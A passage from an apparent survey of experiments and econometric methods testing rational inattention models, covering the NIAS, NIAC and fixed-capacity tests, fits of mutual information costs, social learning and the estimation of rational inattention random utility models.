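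The second experiment, with 45 students, tested whether adding an option could make people choose an existing one more often. One button paid a sure 23. Another paid 21 if 49 balls were red and 25 if 51 were. With only these two buttons, knowing the state for certain would raise the expected payoff from 23 to 24, so participants had little reason to look closely. The other problems added a third button, which in its most extreme version paid 40 if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. With that version, knowing the state would raise the expected payoff by 9.5. A participant who looked closely and concluded that 51 balls were red would now choose the second button, which they might have ignored before. Caplin and Dean found this spillover in their data.

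The third experiment changed which states were important to tell apart, and the 24 participants shifted their attention to the distinctions that mattered.

The spillover is evidence against two other explanations of random choice. In random utility models, people's tastes vary from one occasion to the next. In signal detection theory, people receive a noisy signal that they can't change. Under both explanations, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones.

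Dean and Neligh repeated the spillover test with 28 participants, this time paying in probability points. The sure button paid 50 points. Depending on the treatment, the second button paid 30 or 40 points if 49 balls were red and 52 or 55 if 51 were. Adding a third button, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were, raised the probability of choosing the second button from 28.3% to 55.6% when 51 balls were red. When 49 were red, which made the second button a poor choice, the probability rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. The effect was individually significant for 39% of participants, though with only 75 rounds per problem, an individual test can easily miss a real effect.

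In the ball task with four rewards, 81% of the 52 participants showed no significant violation of NIAS or NIAC. Another 17% violated only NIAC, and 2% violated only NIAS. Some participants were close to 50% accuracy at both 5 and 95 points, some were nearly perfect at both, and others were much more accurate at 95 points than at 5. Participants were more accurate in the first block of rounds than later, whichever reward came first. When Dean and Neligh left out each person's first block, the share with no significant violation rose to 88%.

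Dewan and Neligh found similar rates among the 81 participants in their dot-counting task. To test NIAC, they fitted a cubic curve to each person's answers and checked whether it fit significantly better than a curve that never falls as the reward rises. They could not reject NIAC for 77 people or NIAS for 74, and they could reject neither condition for 70.

Only 42 of these 70, however, became detectably more accurate at higher rewards. People with a fixed signal would also pass, so the other 28 provide no evidence that anyone was weighing costs against benefits.

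### Fixed capacity in five tasks

Caplin and colleagues reanalysed pooled data from five tasks to find out whether people's choices fit a fixed capacity.

Two of the tasks come from Dean and Neligh. One is the ball task. In the other, 55 participants judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct, for 5 or 95 points.

The third task comes from a 2020 experiment by Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov on the online platform MTurk. Participants saw 24 polygons with seven to ten sides and judged whether there were more heptagons or more nonagons. The difference between the two counts was fixed for each participant at 1, 2, 3 or 6. Each person played 40 rounds, with rewards of up to 32 points towards a $10 prize. To make the prize lottery credible online, the experimenters had participants stop their computer's clock and used its last two digits as the random draw.

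The last two tasks come from Dewan and Neligh's study, in which the same 81 participants counted dots and judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Forty-one participants played for 10 dollars and 40 for 20. Each participant saw each reward only once, so Caplin and colleagues divided the 100 rewards into four groups of 25.

The table shows whether the point estimates satisfy NIAS and NIAC, without allowing for sampling error. The accuracies are calculated from the payoffs that Caplin and colleagues report.

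| Task | Accuracy from lowest to highest reward | NIAS | NIAC | p-value for NIS | IDI | IEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 67%, 71%, 72%, 75% | Pass | Pass | Below 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Equations | 83%, 84% | Pass | Pass | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Polygons | 63%, 66%, 66%, 66%, 69%, 68% | Pass | Fail | Below 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Dots | 48%, 54%, 64%, 71% | Pass | Pass | Below 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
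| Angles | 45%, 44%, 46%, 44% | Pass | Fail | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The data from the ball, polygon and dot tasks reject a fixed capacity. Because pooling preserves NIS, at least some participants in each of these tasks must have used better information when the reward was higher. The effect is largest in the dot task. With the information they used for the highest rewards, participants would have been right 71% of the time at the lowest rewards instead of 48%.

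The polygon data fail NIAC mainly because accuracy drops slightly between 16 and 32 points. This drop has a p-value of 0.21, and each person had only three rounds at 16 points and two at 32, so it is weak evidence against costly information. NIAC also fails at each of the four difficulty levels, where the samples are even smaller. The largest drop, from 63% to 59% at the hardest level, has a p-value of 0.08.

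In the angle task, accuracy hardly changes with the reward. The estimates violate NIAC, but we should expect this if true accuracy is constant, because four equally precise estimates of the same number are in increasing order only one time in 24. Among the participants playing for 10 dollars, the estimates also violate NIAS. The paper gives two different sets of p-values for NIS in the separate prize groups, but none is below 0.45.

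A person can count dots by looking at them longer, but may not judge an angle much better that way. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may reach the limit of their perception even at low rewards, or that they could do better but only with more effort than these rewards justify. The equation data don't reject a fixed capacity either, but this is less informative because participants were already right 83% of the time for 5 points and there were only two rewards to compare.

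Caplin, Martin and Marx applied the same conditions to a machine-learning algorithm trained to identify pneumonia from chest X-rays. The loss function, which penalizes errors during training, takes the place of the payoffs. A fixed capacity would mean that training always picks, from the same set of possible calculations, the one that does best under the loss function in use. They report that the algorithm's predictions satisfied NIAS and NIAC but violated NIS, because under at least one loss function the algorithm would have done better with the information revealed by its predictions under another. As with most of the human tasks, some information cost can explain the predictions but a fixed capacity cannot.

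### Mutual information, person by person

The pooled ball data reject a common $\theta$, but differences between people could explain this. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each person's accuracy at pairs of rewards. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than mutual information costs predict in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in 8. Tests at the 5% level would give about 11 significant results by chance. Of the participants they could classify, 21 had accuracy that rose significantly too slowly in some comparisons and never too fast, 4 showed only the reverse, 2 showed both, and 21 showed no significant violation.

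Pooling data from different people can't explain these results. Variation in difficulty between one person's rounds could, because it has the same effect as differences between people, but Dean and Neligh expect this variation to be small.

They also fitted several cost functions to each person's choices and compared them using a measure that penalizes extra parameters. Mutual information fit best for 29% of participants. For 42%, the best model was either a power of mutual information or a cost based on a more general form of entropy. The remaining 29% were best described as ignoring the screen. For the pooled data, the best-fitting power was 4.2, which means the cost of additional information rises steeply with the amount a person is already learning.

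Another of their experiments tested whether accuracy depends on how close the number of red balls is to 50. The 23 participants said which side of the midpoint the number was on, and there were between 8 and 20 possible numbers. Under mutual information, accuracy should be the same for all numbers on the same side. Instead, it rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. For 73% of participants, the best model used a cost proposed by Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, which makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart.

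This failure may depend on the task. In a 2017 draft, Dean and Neligh also reported a letter-recognition version in which mutual information's prediction of equal accuracy was a reasonable approximation.

Mutual information does better in Dewan and Neligh's dot task. With five possible answers, it predicts that accuracy follows

$$\frac{e^{r/\theta}}{4+e^{r/\theta}},$$

an S-shaped curve that starts at 20%. If people instead pay for more precise, normally distributed signals, accuracy should rise quickly at first and then more slowly. If they pay a fixed cost to look carefully, it should jump at some reward. Dewan and Neligh compared nine models for the 42 participants who responded to rewards.

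| Best-fitting model | Participants |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 19 |
| Fixed cost | 10 |
| Tsallis entropy | 7 |
| Normally distributed signals | 6 |

This comparison concerns only how accuracy changes with the reward. Mutual information also implies that a participant shown 40 dots is as likely to answer "38" as "39", but Dewan and Neligh note that such symmetry does not generally hold in their data. The best of the nine models can also fit poorly, especially with only 100 answers per person.

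They tested separately for jumps in accuracy and could not rule one out for 29 of the 42. Their test assumes a jump unless the data show otherwise, so this number probably overstates how common jumps are. A jump would be evidence against a strictly convex cost but not against convexity itself, because a cost with a straight segment also produces one. An example is the imaginary agent who, at a reward of 20, switches from ignoring the screen to glancing at it.

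### Changing the odds

Dean and Neligh tested Locally Invariant Posteriors with 54 participants. Under this property, people keep the posteriors they had at even odds as long as the new prior lies between those posteriors, and stop looking once it falls outside that range. The screen showed either 47 or 53 red balls, and a correct answer about which it was always paid 10 dollars. The announced probability of 47 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%.

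Participants took the announced odds into account. At most 2% significantly violated NIAS at the first three priors, and 11% did at the 85% prior. The evidence on posteriors is mixed. Between 27% and 35% of the people who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. This difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have stopped looking did not.

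Variation in difficulty might explain part of this, since someone who normally wouldn't look might do so when the balls happen to form an easy pattern. For participants who should have kept looking, Dean and Neligh compared the posteriors after each answer with those at even odds. Only one of the six differences was significant at the 10% level.

Denti also analysed Dean and Neligh's data and found that participants violate posterior separability. The violations can't come from the pooled table for the four rewards, which passes Denti's condition, or from data in which only the prior varies, which can never violate that condition.

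### Learning before seeing someone else's guess

In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) tested posterior separability by telling participants that, after looking at the screen, they would see another person's guess. They recruited 600 people online to judge whether a grid of 225 balls contained 115 orange and 110 purple balls or the reverse. Half earned $1.25 for each correct guess and were right 69% of the time, while the other half earned 5 cents and were right 63% of the time.

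Another 393 people did a similar task in three steps. They looked at a grid for as long as they liked and made an unpaid first guess. They then saw the guess of one of the earlier participants, knowing how much that person had earned for being right. Last, they made a second guess, which paid 50 cents if correct.

Suppose the cost is posterior-separable, treats the two colours alike, and is strictly convex. Evidence weaker than the other person's guess is useless, because the participant would follow that guess anyway. If the evidence is stronger, the participant always follows it instead. Each strength of evidence has its own cost, so a participant who gathers any evidence should choose the strength with the highest net payoff. That strength doesn't depend on the other person's accuracy.

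For example, suppose a participant working alone does best by studying the grid enough to be right 75% of the time, and the effort is as bad for them as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. Studying is then worth as much to them as being right 70% of the time without effort. They should skip the grid and copy the other person's guess if that person is right more than 70% of the time, and study the grid and ignore the guess if that person is right less often. Participants should therefore never study the grid more because the other person is more accurate, and unless the two options are equally good, they should never study the grid and then let the other person's guess change their answer.

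Participants violated both predictions. Those with a well-paid, more accurate partner looked at the grid for about 32 seconds on average, compared with about 26 seconds for those with a poorly paid partner. Their first guesses were nearly equally accurate, at 68.4% and 67.6%. People who had looked for at least ten seconds switched about 20% of the time when they saw a guess that contradicted their own.

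The difference in looking time could also come from two practice rounds, in which participants with well-paid partners earned 1.25 dollars per correct guess and the others earned 5 cents. This may have affected how hard they tried later. The switching is harder to explain this way. Dasaratha and He suggest that it could be rational if the cost of attention rises over time. Someone who loses track while counting, for example, might rely on the other person instead of starting again. Dasaratha and He also conjecture that f-information and the smooth costs studied by Lipnowski and Ravid could explain the switching.

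### Estimating the model from ordinary choice data

Outside the laboratory, researchers often see each person choose only once and know neither the payoffs nor the prior. Recent econometric work assumes a mutual information cost to recover preferences, so it does not test that assumption.

*Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Zhu, 2026) divides each option's payoff into a part the person already knows and a part they can learn about. Both parts depend on characteristics the researcher observes, such as travel time, and on others the researcher does not. Zhu fixes $\theta$ and the prior in advance. For each trial set of preferences, a computer solves every person's information problem to find the overall probability that they choose each option. It then uses Matějka and McKay's formula to calculate how likely the observed choices are. The estimate is the set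 of preferences that makes the observed choices most likely.

Solving the information problem so many times is slow, and standard methods fail when some options have an overall probability of zero. Zhu's algorithm starts with a fast method and switches to a slower, more robust one when a probability approaches zero. In simulations, the estimates become more accurate as the sample grows, and the 95% confidence intervals contain the true values close to 95% of the time.

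In an experiment calibrated to Canadian travel data, Zhu also compares the rational inattention model with an ordinary logit model, which assumes that people know all the payoffs. The two fit the choices about equally well, but the rational inattention model comes closer to the true preferences and better predicts how choices respond to shorter travel times. A researcher would therefore be unable to tell from good fit alone whether travellers were fully informed.

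In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) ask what researchers could learn from an unlimited sample of such data. They show that researchers can recover how some observed characteristics affect payoffs, even without knowing people's priors or how unobserved differences between people are distributed. Researchers can also recover the prior from choices if there are no unobserved differences; otherwise, they must assume that people's beliefs are not too far from the actual distribution of payoffs.
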